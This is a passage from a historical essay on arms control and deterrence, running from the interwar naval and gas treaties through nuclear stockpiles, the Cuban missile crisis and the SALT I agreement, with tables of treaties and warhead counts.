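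Britain had also made a separate deal with Germany, which the Versailles treaty of 1919 had forbidden to have submarines and left with a handful of old battleships. In the Anglo-German Naval Agreement of June 1935, Britain accepted a German fleet of 35% of its own tonnage. Germany could have 45% of Britain's submarine tonnage, or up to 100% if it gave notice. Before 1914 Tirpitz had offered to accept roughly 60% in battleships, so 35% looked like a good bargain. But Germany's fleet was so small that its shipyards could build at full speed for years without reaching the limit, and the fleet was still well below 35% when Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939. Germany also lied about the size of individual ships. It declared the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons, but the ship was over 41,000. The agreement restrained Germany very little, and by making it without consulting France,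 Britain helped Hitler to discard the Versailles limits.

### Why governments could limit battleships but not armies

Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to how well each country could check the others without their help. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers reported on the yards. The British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" to verify the number of ships and the size of their guns. Germany hid a few thousand tons of the *Bismarck*'s displacement, but a navy could not hide a whole battleship. If a country cheated, its rivals would have time to start ships of their own. The Washington treaty therefore required countries to report the dates and dimensions of new ships, but included no inspections.

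Soldiers and aircraft were much harder to count in any useful way. A country with conscription could turn trained civilians back into soldiers within weeks. British officials noted that France could expand its air force at once in an emergency by drafting skilled mechanics from ordinary trades. Factories making airliners could switch to bombers, and an air force could take over the airliners themselves for military use.

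Inspectors might have been able to check such limits. Allied officers had supervised Germany's disarmament after 1919, and the British and French thought the system had worked. The inspectors had no access to the Soviet Union, where the German army secretly trained pilots and tank crews, but the system kept the German army small. France wanted similar inspections in any general agreement on land and air forces.

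Britain refused to accept inspections for itself. Its stocks of war material had fallen so low that the Admiralty considered their level safe only while other countries did not know about it. The navy minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had also promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help France if Germany attacked, and inspectors would have shown the French how little help it could give. The Americans feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines. An inspection thorough enough to prove compliance would also have revealed weaknesses, a difficulty known as the transparency-security trade-off.

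This was one of many problems at the League of Nations disarmament conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932 with about 60 states. One popular idea was to ban "offensive" weapons and allow defensive ones, but the technical committees could not agree on which were which because each government tended to classify its own favourite weapons as defensive. In June President Herbert Hoover proposed abolishing tanks, bombers and large mobile guns, and cutting land forces by about a third. The British were willing to ban bombing except for what they called police purposes in remote regions of their empire.

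The deepest disagreement was between France and Germany. Germany's army was limited to 100,000 men, with no tanks or military aircraft, and its government demanded equal treatment. France had lost more than a million soldiers and had a smaller population than Germany, so it would not give up its superiority without firm guarantees of help. In March 1933 the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, proposed armies of 200,000 men each for France, Germany and Italy. Hitler was already chancellor by then, and Germany left the conference and the League in October. The talks ended without agreement in June 1934.

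Inspection explains part of this failure but not all of it. Coe and Vaynman's documents show that Britain did fear inspection. But France wanted Germany to remain weaker and Germany wanted to be at least equal, so there may have been no ratio both would have accepted, however well they could check compliance. After January 1933 Germany was also led by Hitler, who intended to conquer territory and had little reason to accept any limit that would have prevented a war he wanted.

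### Poison gas: the treaty and the threat

Gas allows a closer comparison between a legal ban and fear of retaliation, because both applied to the same weapon. In April 1915, at Ypres in Belgium, the German army released 170 tons of chlorine from canisters and argued that the Hague ban of 1899 covered only projectiles. Britain and France retaliated with gas, and by 1918 the armies had fired 66 million gas shells. Scharre and Lamberth estimate that gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1% of everyone killed in the war.

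The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but did not forbid countries to make or store them. Many governments ratified it on condition that they could use gas against an enemy that used it first. For them the Protocol was in effect a promise not to use gas first, and they could still threaten to retaliate.

The following cases show whether the ban or the threat better matches what happened. "Ratified" refers to the country deciding whether to use gas.

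| Possible user and target | Ratified the Protocol? | Could the target reply with gas? | Used gas? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy against Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Japan against China, 1937–45 | No | No | Yes |
| Germany against Britain, 1939–45 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Germany against the Soviet Union, 1941–45 | Yes | Yes | No |
| United States against Japan, 1941–45 | No | Yes, but hardly by 1945 | No |

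Italy began using mustard gas in Ethiopia in December 1935, dropping it in bombs and spraying it from aircraft onto soldiers and villagers who had almost no protection. Italy and Ethiopia were both parties to the Protocol. The League had imposed economic sanctions on Italy for invading, but they did not cover oil, and the League lifted them in July 1936 after Italy had won. Japan, which had signed the Protocol but not ratified it, repeatedly used gas against Chinese troops, who had no gas weapons and often no masks.

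Fear of retaliation explains the pattern much better than the law does, and some wartime records support this directly. In July 1944, when German flying bombs were hitting London, Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider drenching German cities with gas and told them it was absurd to bring morality into the matter. They advised against it because gas would probably not be decisive and Germany would retaliate. Germany had nerve agents far deadlier than anything its enemies possessed, but it was deterred partly by an expert's mistaken warning to Hitler in 1943 that the Allies probably had them too.

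Armies also had practical reasons to avoid gas. It depended on the wind, contaminated ground that attackers wanted to cross, and forced them to fight in masks. The German army relied on fast advances and on hundreds of thousands of horses, which were hard to protect. Few armies had prepared to fight a long gas war. In the summer of 1940, when Britain most expected to need gas against an invasion, it had very little. Scharre and Lamberth think the main difference from the First World War was that commanders now knew gas would not win battles. Germany had tried it in 1915 partly because nobody yet knew whether it would.

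These reasons are difficult to separate because they reinforce each other. For example, a threat to retaliate is more effective when the weapon offers little advantage. The last row of the table is the most useful case because neither the Protocol nor fear of retaliation explains it well. By 1945 Japan could do little to retaliate against the United States, and American planners considered gas for the invasion of Japan, but the United States had not used it when the war ended. President Franklin Roosevelt had publicly condemned gas and promised that the United States would not use it first. His attitude and the availability of other ways to destroy Japanese cities probably both mattered. It is hard to know whether the restraint would have lasted through an invasion.

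By 1945 Hitler's government had little left to lose, so fear of retaliation should also have weakened in Germany. But by then Germany had lost control of the air and much of its ability to make or deliver gas.

The Protocol may also have helped governments to settle on "no gas", a simple limit of the kind that Schelling thought rivals could keep without discussion. Scharre and Lamberth think it did, but do not consider it decisive. The rules for submarines show how little a treaty could do without such favourable conditions. The London treaty of 1930 required submarines to get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. A submarine that surfaced to do this was easy to ram or shoot, and had no room for the crew. Germany began relaxing its rules within weeks of the war starting in 1939. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl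 Harbor.

Neither the Protocol nor the fear of gas limited the competition to acquire it. Scharre and Lamberth estimate that Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. Every government had a reason to keep such a stockpile as a deterrent, and the Protocol allowed it to.

### The bomber

Fear of bombing in the 1930s was probably the nearest thing before 1945 to fear of nuclear war. German air raids on Britain in the First World War killed only about 1,400 people but caused panic in London. The Italian air theorist Giulio Douhet predicted that bombing cities would make civilians rise up and demand peace. Hugh Trenchard, the head of Britain's air force, claimed, apparently without evidence, that the effect of bombing on morale was 20 times its physical effect. In 1937 British planners used an estimate of 600,000 dead in the first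 60 days of a war with Germany.

These forecasts were one reason Britain and France gave way over Czechoslovakia at Munich in 1938, although the German air force could not yet have carried out such an attack on Britain from bases in Germany. The expected cost of war thus deterred Britain and France, which wanted to keep the existing borders, more than Germany, which wanted to change them. Hitler expected short wars against isolated opponents, and his rivals' fear of a long war encouraged him to take more risks. In 1939 Britain and France declared war, although they still expected terrible air raids.

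Fear of the bomber also led countries to build more weapons. Many people believed that bombers would always get through, and the obvious response was to build enough of them to hit the enemy's cities first and harder. Britain invested heavily in long-range bombers for this reason. From the mid-1930s it also built fighters and radar stations, which turned out to make bombing much less certain to succeed.

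Governments tried to restrain the use of bombers. Negotiators drafted rules for air warfare in 1923, but no government formally adopted them. The rules would have allowed attacks on military targets in cities under some conditions, with complicated exceptions near the front line. In September 1939 Roosevelt asked the warring governments not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany bombed Warsaw anyway, arguing that the city was defended and therefore a lawful target. Poland could barely retaliate and managed a single raid on a German factory.

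Germany was more careful against Britain at first. Hitler did not want to start an air war with an enemy that could retaliate, and reserved the decision on "terror attacks" for himself. Britain also avoided bombing targets on German soil until May 1940, when German bombers killed about 1,000 people in Rotterdam and Allied newspapers reported 30,000 deaths. British bombers then attacked German railways and oil plants, but were so inaccurate that they often hit the surrounding towns. On 24 August 1940 some German crews lost their way at night and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Germany began its long bombing campaign against London.

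Scharre and Lamberth argue that restraint failed for bombing but not for gas because there was no clear line between acceptable and unacceptable bombing. Each step, from ships to factories to the streets around the factories, was only slightly worse than the last, and each side thought it was retaliating. Leaders could keep gas under central control, but they could not control where a lost bomber crew released its bombs. This explains how restraint broke down in 1940, but it explains less well why the bombing continued for five years. After the fall of France, Britain had few other ways to hurt Germany, so it valued bombing more than any army valued gas.

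By the end of the war, British bombers had destroyed at least 40% of more than 20 German cities. In Britain, bombing killed about 60,000 civilians over the whole war, a tenth of the number planners had expected in two months. Neither country's population forced its government to make peace. Like Bloch, the forecasters had underestimated how much damage a society could absorb when the damage was spread over months and years. The atomic bomb destroyed most of Hiroshima in a single morning in August 1945, leaving no time to adapt.

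## 1945 to 1962: nuclear deterrence and an unlimited build-up

The destruction of Hiroshima revived the argument that Bloch had based on the rifle, and made the destructiveness of war much harder to doubt. Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, pointed out that ordinary bombs could already wreck a city as thoroughly, though more slowly. He argued that no victory would be worth it to an attacker that expected retaliation in kind, because even in winning it would suffer far more physical destruction than Germany just had in defeat. The American military had until then existed mainly to win wars, but Brodie wrote that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them".

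Brodie didn't think the bomb made war impossible, noting that the conditions of modern war should have been enough to deter Hitler but had not been. A government that could use the bomb without fear of retaliation would find aggression more tempting than before, so the first task was to make sure the United States could always strike back. Retaliation did not have to be certain, because a good chance of it, or even a belief in that chance, would deter an attack. Brodie also thought that having more bombs than the other side would make relatively little difference, and if both governments had accepted this, they could have stopped building early.

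### The Baruch Plan

American officials first tried to put the bomb under international control. In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, endorsed a plan shaped largely by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Under the plan, an Atomic Development Authority would own and run all the world's facilities and materials needed to make bombs. No country would be allowed its own uranium plant, so inspectors would not have to judge whether one was peaceful.

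President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to negotiate. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Baruch's one major change was to add "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the UN Security Council could veto. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) explains that the United States would destroy its bombs only once the authority could ensure that nobody else could build any. Five days after Baruch presented the plan in June 1946, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which every country would ban and give up nuclear weapons before discussing how to check compliance.

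Each order left one side exposed during the transition. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign inspectors and give up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have lost its main counterweight to the Soviet army before anyone had inspected anything. The end point was dangerous too. A few hidden bombs matter much less when everyone has hundreds, but a country that hid a few after every other country disarmed would have a monopoly. In his essay, Brodie therefore thought any system of control had to be practically 100% effective.

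The UN commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked it. Baruch's punishment clause was probably not decisive. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses Stalin's papers to show that in November 1946 he approved a call for permanent international inspection, after one of his scientific advisers had warned that Moscow appeared to oppose any verification at all. Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not either.

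The United States offered no serious concessions because it was bringing its troops home from Europe and wanted the bomb to deter the Soviet army. The wish to deter was therefore one of the obstacles to the treaty, but this does not show that deterrence made a treaty unnecessary.

### What the two sides built

The United States had nine bombs when Baruch made his speech. The table shows each country's warhead stockpile. The American figures come from declassified records, which Air Force Magazine's *Atomic Boom and Bust* (2010) charts up to 2009. The Soviet figures are outside estimates, like those in *Historical nuclear weapons stockpiles and nuclear tests by country*.

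| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 | 1954 | 1,703 | 150 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 | 1955 | 2,422 | 200 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 | 1956 | 3,692 | 426 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 | 1957 | 5,543 | 660 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 | 1958 | 7,345 | 869 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 | 1959 | 12,298 | 1,060 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 | 1960 | 18,638 | 1,605 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 | 1961 | 22,229 | 2,471 |
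| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 | 1962 | 25,540 | 3,322 |

Between 1958 and 1960 the American stockpile grew by about 15 warheads a day. It peaked at 31,255 in 1967, according to NNSA (2024), the agency that maintains American warheads. The Soviet Union kept building and had about 39,000 by 1985. The Diplomat's *Nuclear Weapon Stockpiles Past and Present* (2013) estimates that the world total reached almost 64,500 in 1986.

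The gap in bombers and missiles was just as wide. At the end of 1955 the US Strategic Air Command had about 1,300 bombers, most of them medium-range aircraft that needed overseas bases or refuelling in the air to reach Soviet targets. By the end of 1960 it had about 1,700 bombers and its first dozen intercontinental missiles, and the navy had two submarines carrying 16 missiles each. The Soviet Union had between 100 and 150 bombers that could reach the United States, and a few launch pads for intercontinental missiles.

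A Brookings Institution project led by Stephen Schwartz estimated in 1998 that the American nuclear programme had cost about $5.8 trillion since 1940, in 1996 prices and including future waste and clean-up costs. Making the warheads accounted for only about 7% of this, and more than half went on the aircraft, missiles and other forces that would deliver them. For the period just after the missile crisis, *The Structure of Choice Between Deterrence and Defense* (McGuire, 1967) put direct spending on strategic forces at about $45 billion over five years, or more than $60 billion with research and support.

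### Safe weapons and more weapons

The most respectable reason for building more weapons was fear of a disarming first strike. In the late 1950s many commentators assumed that deterrence was automatic once both sides had the hydrogen bomb. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that if the Russians had ten thousand warheads and the Americans had ten bombs and ten obsolete bombers, attacking would still be folly. Wohlstetter (1959), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would reach their targets. Even if the Americans scattered their bombers among ten sites and sheltered them in very strong concrete, the chance of one surviving such an attack would be about one in a million. Any surviving bombers would also need an order to retaliate, enough fuel to reach their targets, and a way past Soviet fighters and missiles. A country's ability to deter an attack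 therefore depends on what it would have left afterwards.

By that measure, a small force that can survive an attack is better than a large one that can't. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) calculated that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10% chance of surviving. A missile submarine hidden in the ocean was close to ideal. Schelling even thought Americans should want the Soviet Union to have undetectable submarines, so that it would not have to fear a surprise attack.

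Schelling also showed that the same reasoning, which seems to favor spending money on protection instead of numbers, can justify large arsenals. Suppose a country needs 100 missiles to survive an attack, and each missile fired at one of them has an even chance of destroying it. If the country starts with 200, the enemy has to fire just over 200 to leave it with too few. If it starts with 400, the enemy needs more than 800, and if it starts with 800, more than 2,400. Larger forces on both sides make it harder to carry out a successful first strike or gain a decisive lead by cheating on an agreement. Schelling called the example too simple to be a strong argument for an arms race, but it does mean that a treaty could set a limit too low for safety.

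The armed services were already inclined towards a build-up. Air Force Magazine reprinted Wohlstetter's article with a preface by its editor, John Loosbrock, who insisted that deterrent strength had to be "overwhelming — not marginal". Loosbrock complained that "minimum deterrence", the idea that a few hundred bombs were enough, appealed to people who wanted to spend the money on other military missions. The navy was indeed promoting its submarines with roughly that argument.

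A bigger obstacle to stopping at a few hundred weapons was that the American air force planned to destroy Soviet bombers and missiles before they could be used, as well as to punish an attack. Rothenberg (1967), in *Strategy, Arms Control, and the Deployment of Defensive Weapons Systems*, describes the version of this plan that emerged in the 1960s. American forces would hit military targets first and hold back a protected reserve that could still destroy Soviet cities, hoping to limit the damage to the United States and end the war on good terms. A plan to destroy the enemy's weapons requires more warheads every time the enemy builds another base, whereas the number of cities to threaten is limited. McGuire adds that an attacker must use more than one single-warhead missile to destroy one in a hardened silo. The first unified American war plan, which took effect in 1961, would have sent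 more than 3,000 weapons against over 1,000 targets if the United States had used everything it had.

Bad intelligence exaggerated the number of Soviet targets. In early 1960 an official American estimate predicted that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles ready by mid-1961. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president that year on the danger of this "missile gap". By September 1961, photographs from the first spy satellites had helped to lower the estimate to between 10 and 25, and the real number seems to have been four. The mistaken estimate had helped to start the American missile programme, but the Kennedy administration did not shrink the programme to match the corrected one and went on to buy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

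In *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, Norris (2013) attributes the size of the stockpile to rivalry between the armed services, the belief that superiority would bring security, and a "hyperactive definition of deterrence". The United States made about 66,500 nuclear weapons of roughly 100 types, including artillery shells, depth charges, land mines and anti-aircraft missiles, as each service wanted its own. Fear of a first strike explains the stockpile's size less well, because a nuclear artillery shell in West Germany might help to stop tanks but would not help bombers in Nebraska survive a surprise attack.

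### Threats that leave something to chance

Governments also wanted bargaining leverage from their arsenals, but a threat to start a nuclear war that would destroy their own country over, for example, the status of West Berlin was not credible. Schelling proposed threatening a risk of war instead of war itself. He imagined a driver held up by an armed hitchhiker. The driver can't plausibly promise to crash the car, but can press the accelerator to the floor until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. This endangers both of them, and neither fully controls the danger. A limited war, or even a crisis in which both sides put their bombers on alert, creates a similar shared risk.

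In the province example, suppose the whole province is worth 100 and each side would lose 1,000 in an all-out nuclear war. No sensible government would choose such a war, but a crisis with a 5% chance of ending in one has an expected loss of 50. A government should back down if it would lose only 30 by doing so, but hold on if it would lose 80. The side that cares more about the dispute has the advantage, and extra warheads make no difference as long as both sides can still destroy each other.

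Additional weapons could matter if they reduced the damage from a war. If the United States could destroy enough Soviet missiles to cut its own losses from 1,000 to 500, it could run a 10% risk of war with the same expected loss, 50, as a 5% risk before. This was the best case for seeking superiority, and it depended on leaders believing that they would accept twice the risk if the damage were halved.

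The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, tried to gain leverage while spending less. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, he boasted about missiles he did not have and demanded that the Western powers leave Berlin, but they stayed. His boasts helped persuade Americans to build more missiles, which left him further behind than before.

### Cuba, October 1962

Khrushchev had plenty of medium-range missiles, which could hit the United States only from nearby. In the summer of 1962 he began secretly sending some to Cuba, both to protect his new ally from an American invasion and to make up for his shortage of intercontinental missiles. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October. Kennedy's military chiefs wanted to bomb the sites and then invade Cuba, but he chose a naval blockade. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return,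 Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States had almost eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, nearly 1,500 bombers, and about 180 intercontinental missiles to the Soviets' 40 or so. Yet Kennedy acted less boldly than we would expect if superiority emboldened leaders. Jervis says in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* that the crisis looks more like a compromise as we learn more about it. Kennedy preferred making concessions to using force or even letting the confrontation go on. Khrushchev still had to give up more, and in public, so we can't rule out that the American nuclear lead helped. But the United States also had far stronger conventional forces around Cuba, and we can't separate the effects of the two advantages in this crisis.

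Fear of war held both leaders back from attacking, though it hadn't stopped Khrushchev from sending the missiles. It had much less effect on events that neither leader controlled or even knew about, several of which happened on 27 October alone. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot without permission from Moscow. Another U-2 got lost near the North Pole and flew over Siberia, and the American fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear missiles. When Kennedy heard about this, he said, "There is always some so-and-so who doesn't get the word." American crews also dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it had a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the exhausted captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it, though witnesses disagree about how close the captain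 came to using it.

American officials also did not know that the Soviet forces in Cuba had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons that they could have used against an invasion. Those who argued for invading had therefore badly underestimated how destructive it was likely to be.

It is unclear how much of the peaceful outcome was luck. The mishaps made both leaders more anxious to settle, as Schelling thought such risks would, and one torpedo would not necessarily have led to all-out war. But their caution could help only because nothing irreversible happened before they reached a deal. Kennedy reportedly guessed that the odds of war were between one in three and even, and the fact that no war followed is weak evidence of whether he was right. As Schelling observed, someone who survives one round of Russian roulette has little reason to decide that the game is safe.

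Much nuclear strategy relies on the idea that leaders can lose control and stumble into war, so historians have reason to be careful here. In *Policy Roundtable II-5*, from the security scholars' forum RJISSF, one contributor notes that Schelling's kind of threat depends on this possibility. Jervis could hardly name a past war that began through such a loss of control. The Cuban missile crisis suggests that leaders in a nuclear crisis try hard to regain control but may not know what they have lost control of.

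The crisis also left both sides unconvinced that they had enough weapons. The Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov reportedly told an American official that the Soviet Union would never be caught in such a position again. The Soviet stockpile nearly doubled in the next three years. The two governments agreed to install a direct communications link and, in 1963, to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground, but neither measure limited the number of weapons.

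### Smaller wars

If both sides are confident that neither will start an all-out war, they may feel freer to fight smaller ones. The political scientist Glenn Snyder described this in 1965, and it became known as the stability-instability paradox. Rothenberg records the contemporary view that the nuclear balance "makes the world safe for conventional war".

Rothenberg doubted that it was so safe. People under attack may not behave sensibly, and neither side could be sure how large a conventional war could get before it escaped control. He concluded that nuclear deterrence probably prevented major provocations but did little to prevent minor ones, and might even encourage them. Schelling's argument leads to a similar conclusion. The risk of nuclear war deters an invasion of West Germany, but shipping rifles to rebels in Africa carries too little of that risk to be deterred.

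The Korean War is a poor example of the paradox, although it is the best-known limited war of the period. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, with Stalin's approval, the United States had 299 warheads and the Soviet Union about five, so there was not yet a nuclear stalemate to make Stalin feel protected. The war does show how rivals can limit a conflict without a treaty, though more than two million people still died. American aircraft mostly stayed out of China, the United States did not use nuclear weapons, and Soviet pilots flew in Chinese and North Korean markings. American officials knew about the pilots but kept quiet because publicity might have forced them to respond.

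Later cases fit the paradox better. Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973 although Israel almost certainly had nuclear weapons, and Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969. Jervis mentions observers who thought the nuclear stalemate gave Moscow the confidence to send arms and troops to Africa. It is difficult to show that any of these governments would have held back if nuclear weapons had not existed.

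The paradox had a clearer effect on budgets. In the 1950s, President Dwight Eisenhower hoped that nuclear threats could replace expensive soldiers, and he cut the army by more than a third. Critics objected that the United States would then have to choose between giving way and starting a nuclear war whenever a small war began. President John F. Kennedy accepted their argument and expanded the army again, while also buying nuclear missiles.

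### Whether the bomb was needed

Mueller argues in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* that the prospect of another Second World War would have kept the peace even without nuclear weapons. The war had killed about 50 million people. The only countries that could start another were its two biggest winners, and both were fairly content with what they had. Soviet leaders preferred subversion and revolution to the kind of conquest that Hitler had attempted. They had also seen how much American factories could produce, having received 409,526 trucks from them. Even if the Red Army had overrun Western Europe, it could not have stopped the United States from mobilising and fighting back, as it had after 1941. Mueller compares nuclear and conventional world war to jumping from the 50th floor and the 5th, because anyone who finds life even slightly satisfying will avoid both.

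The years of American nuclear monopoly offer some support. The United States did not use its advantage to push the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe. Soviet conventional forces were deterring a nuclear power. Mueller notes that General Omar Bradley opposed a preventive atomic attack because the Soviet army could respond by invading Western Europe, which would mean another long and terrible war.

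Jervis agrees that both superpowers were mostly satisfied, but thinks Mueller understates how much worse a nuclear war would be than a conventional one like the Second World War. Most Germans and Japanese survived that war, and many later prospered. The Allies suffered badly but still had good reason to prefer fighting to a Nazi victory. With conventional weapons, a government can also hope to win quickly, as Germany did in 1940 and Israel in 1967, or to negotiate if the war goes badly. A nuclear war might destroy both countries before either could win or negotiate. Satisfied states can also frighten each other into war while trying to protect what they have.

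Nobody can rerun the Cold War without nuclear weapons, so the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Weapons in a Changing Global Order* rightly calls Mueller's claim impossible to prove or disprove. Jervis seems more persuasive about crises, because it is hard to imagine anyone telling Kennedy that a nuclear war would be short and leave the country better off. Mueller may still be right that a deliberate Soviet invasion of Western Europe was never likely.

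Mueller and Jervis disagree, but both of their arguments imply that most of the warheads were unnecessary for deterrence. If Mueller is right, nobody wanted to make the attack that tens of thousands of warheads were meant to deter, and if Jervis is right, a small fraction of them would have been enough. Mueller suggested that nuclear weapons had changed little except "our way of talking, gesturing, and spending money", and expected the competition to fade away eventually from boredom. When he published this in 1988, the two stockpiles together still held about 60,000 warheads.

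## 1963 to 1993: treaties between rivals who already deterred each other

By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each had enough protected missiles and submarines to destroy the other even after a surprise attack. They kept negotiating treaties, with a few interruptions, for the next twenty-five years. If fear of war could replace treaties, the two governments should have lost interest in them once they had these forces. The table shows what the period's main agreements limited and what they left unrestricted. Where the two countries had different limits, the American one comes first.

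| Agreement | What it limited | What it left free | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests, and all weapons | Sensors outside the country |
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles: 1,054 and 1,618 on land, up to 710 and 950 on submarines | Bombers, warheads per missile, accuracy | Satellites |
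| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences: two sites each, with 100 interceptors at each site; one site from 1974 | Research | Satellites and radar |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | Research on protection | None agreed |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Similar missiles on ships and aircraft | Inspections and satellites |
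| START I, 1991 | 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers each, with 6,000 warheads by the treaty's count | Short-range weapons, warheads in storage | Inspections, exchanged data and satellites |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | All chemical weapons | Research on protection | Inspections |

### Pausing tests and banning them

The pause in nuclear testing that Schelling used as an example of tacit restraint began in 1958. The Soviet Union announced in March that it would stop, and the United States and Britain followed at the end of October. After two last Soviet tests in early November, none of the three exploded a nuclear weapon for almost three years. President Eisenhower said at the end of 1959 that the United States no longer considered itself bound by the pause, but it still did not test.

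Khrushchev ended the pause on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, with about two days' notice. The Soviet Union then carried out more than 50 tests in just over two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, at about 50 megatons. Such a series takes months to prepare, so Soviet scientists must have been preparing during the pause. The United States tested a bomb underground two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed testing, but did not begin a large series in the atmosphere until the following April. Because the two sides had no agreed way to check whether the other was preparing to resume, the side that prepared first had an advantage.

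Meanwhile, negotiators were trying to ban all tests by treaty. They could not agree on how to verify a ban on underground explosions, which instruments abroad could not always distinguish from earthquakes. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union offered three. According to Coe and Vaynman, the Soviets objected that compulsory inspections would amount to espionage. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain settled for banning the tests that each could detect from a distance.

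None of the three tested in the atmosphere again, so the treaty did much better than the moratorium, but it also restricted less. A government that wanted a new warhead could still test it underground, and the two superpowers did so more than 1,000 times. Kennedy had promised his military chiefs an active underground testing programme in return for their support. The treaty barely slowed the competition to design better warheads, but it greatly reduced radioactive fallout, although France and China did not sign and continued testing above ground for years.

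### Counting silos from space

In January 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with inspectors to check it. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections. American officials did not really want them either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about American warheads and the devices that helped them get past defences. Coe and Vaynman report that one senior official later said inspection was "no more acceptable to the Americans than to the Russians". Yet the Americans thought they could not verify a freeze without inspections, so the proposal failed.

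In 1972, after the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), the two governments agreed to limit many of the same forces. Coe and Vaynman think better spy satellites made the agreement possible. The satellites could locate missile silos and monitor submarine construction, so the United States dropped its demand for inspections. Satellites could not show how many missiles a factory had made, so negotiators limited launchers (silos and submarine tubes) instead of missiles.

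Parity in missile numbers may also explain the change. In 1964 the United States had several times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union, so a freeze would have made Soviet inferiority permanent. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more launchers than the United States. *SALT II*, a U.S. Department of Defense history, attributes the Nixon administration's decision to negotiate to this new parity. Both explanations may be right, because parity gave Moscow a reason to accept a limit and satellites gave Washington a reason to trust that Moscow would keep it. Both conditions changed between 1964 and 1972, so these two cases cannot show which mattered more.

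### More warheads on the same missiles

SALT I allowed the Soviet Union over 50% more land-based launchers than the United States. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* explained that Nixon accepted this because the United States had more long-range bombers and more accurate missiles. The United States was also ahead in fitting missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which are warheads that can each hit a different target, and SALT I did not limit them.

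The table below shows what happened to land-based intercontinental missiles. The American warhead figures come from NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*. The Soviet figures use archival data from Podvig (2008), *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*. They leave out some older missiles and count each cluster of warheads that could not be aimed separately as one warhead.

| | Launchers | Warheads |
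|---|---|---|
| United States, 1970 | 1,054 | 1,306 |
| United States, 1975 | 1,054 | 2,251 |
| Soviet Union, 1972 | 1,293 | 1,293 |
| Soviet Union, 1985 | 1,397 | about 6,100 |

According to the Pentagon's published counts, which include submarines and bombers, American strategic warheads rose from 5,700 in mid-1972 to 9,000 at the start of 1981, and Soviet ones from 2,500 to 7,000. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US - USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, consider these figures too low, partly because the Pentagon did not want to reveal how many bombs its aircraft would carry.

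The Pentagon history argues that SALT made the arms race worse by leaving MIRVs and modernisation unrestricted, but this is difficult to prove. The United States had begun deploying MIRVs in 1970, two years before the agreement, and the Soviet Union would probably have copied them anyway. Without a limit on launchers, the Soviet Union might have put them on more missiles. But the two governments did miss a chance to stop MIRVs early. In 1970 the Americans proposed banning MIRV testing and deployment, with inspections that Moscow was almost certain to refuse. The Soviet Union proposed banning production and deployment but allowing tests, which would have let it catch up.

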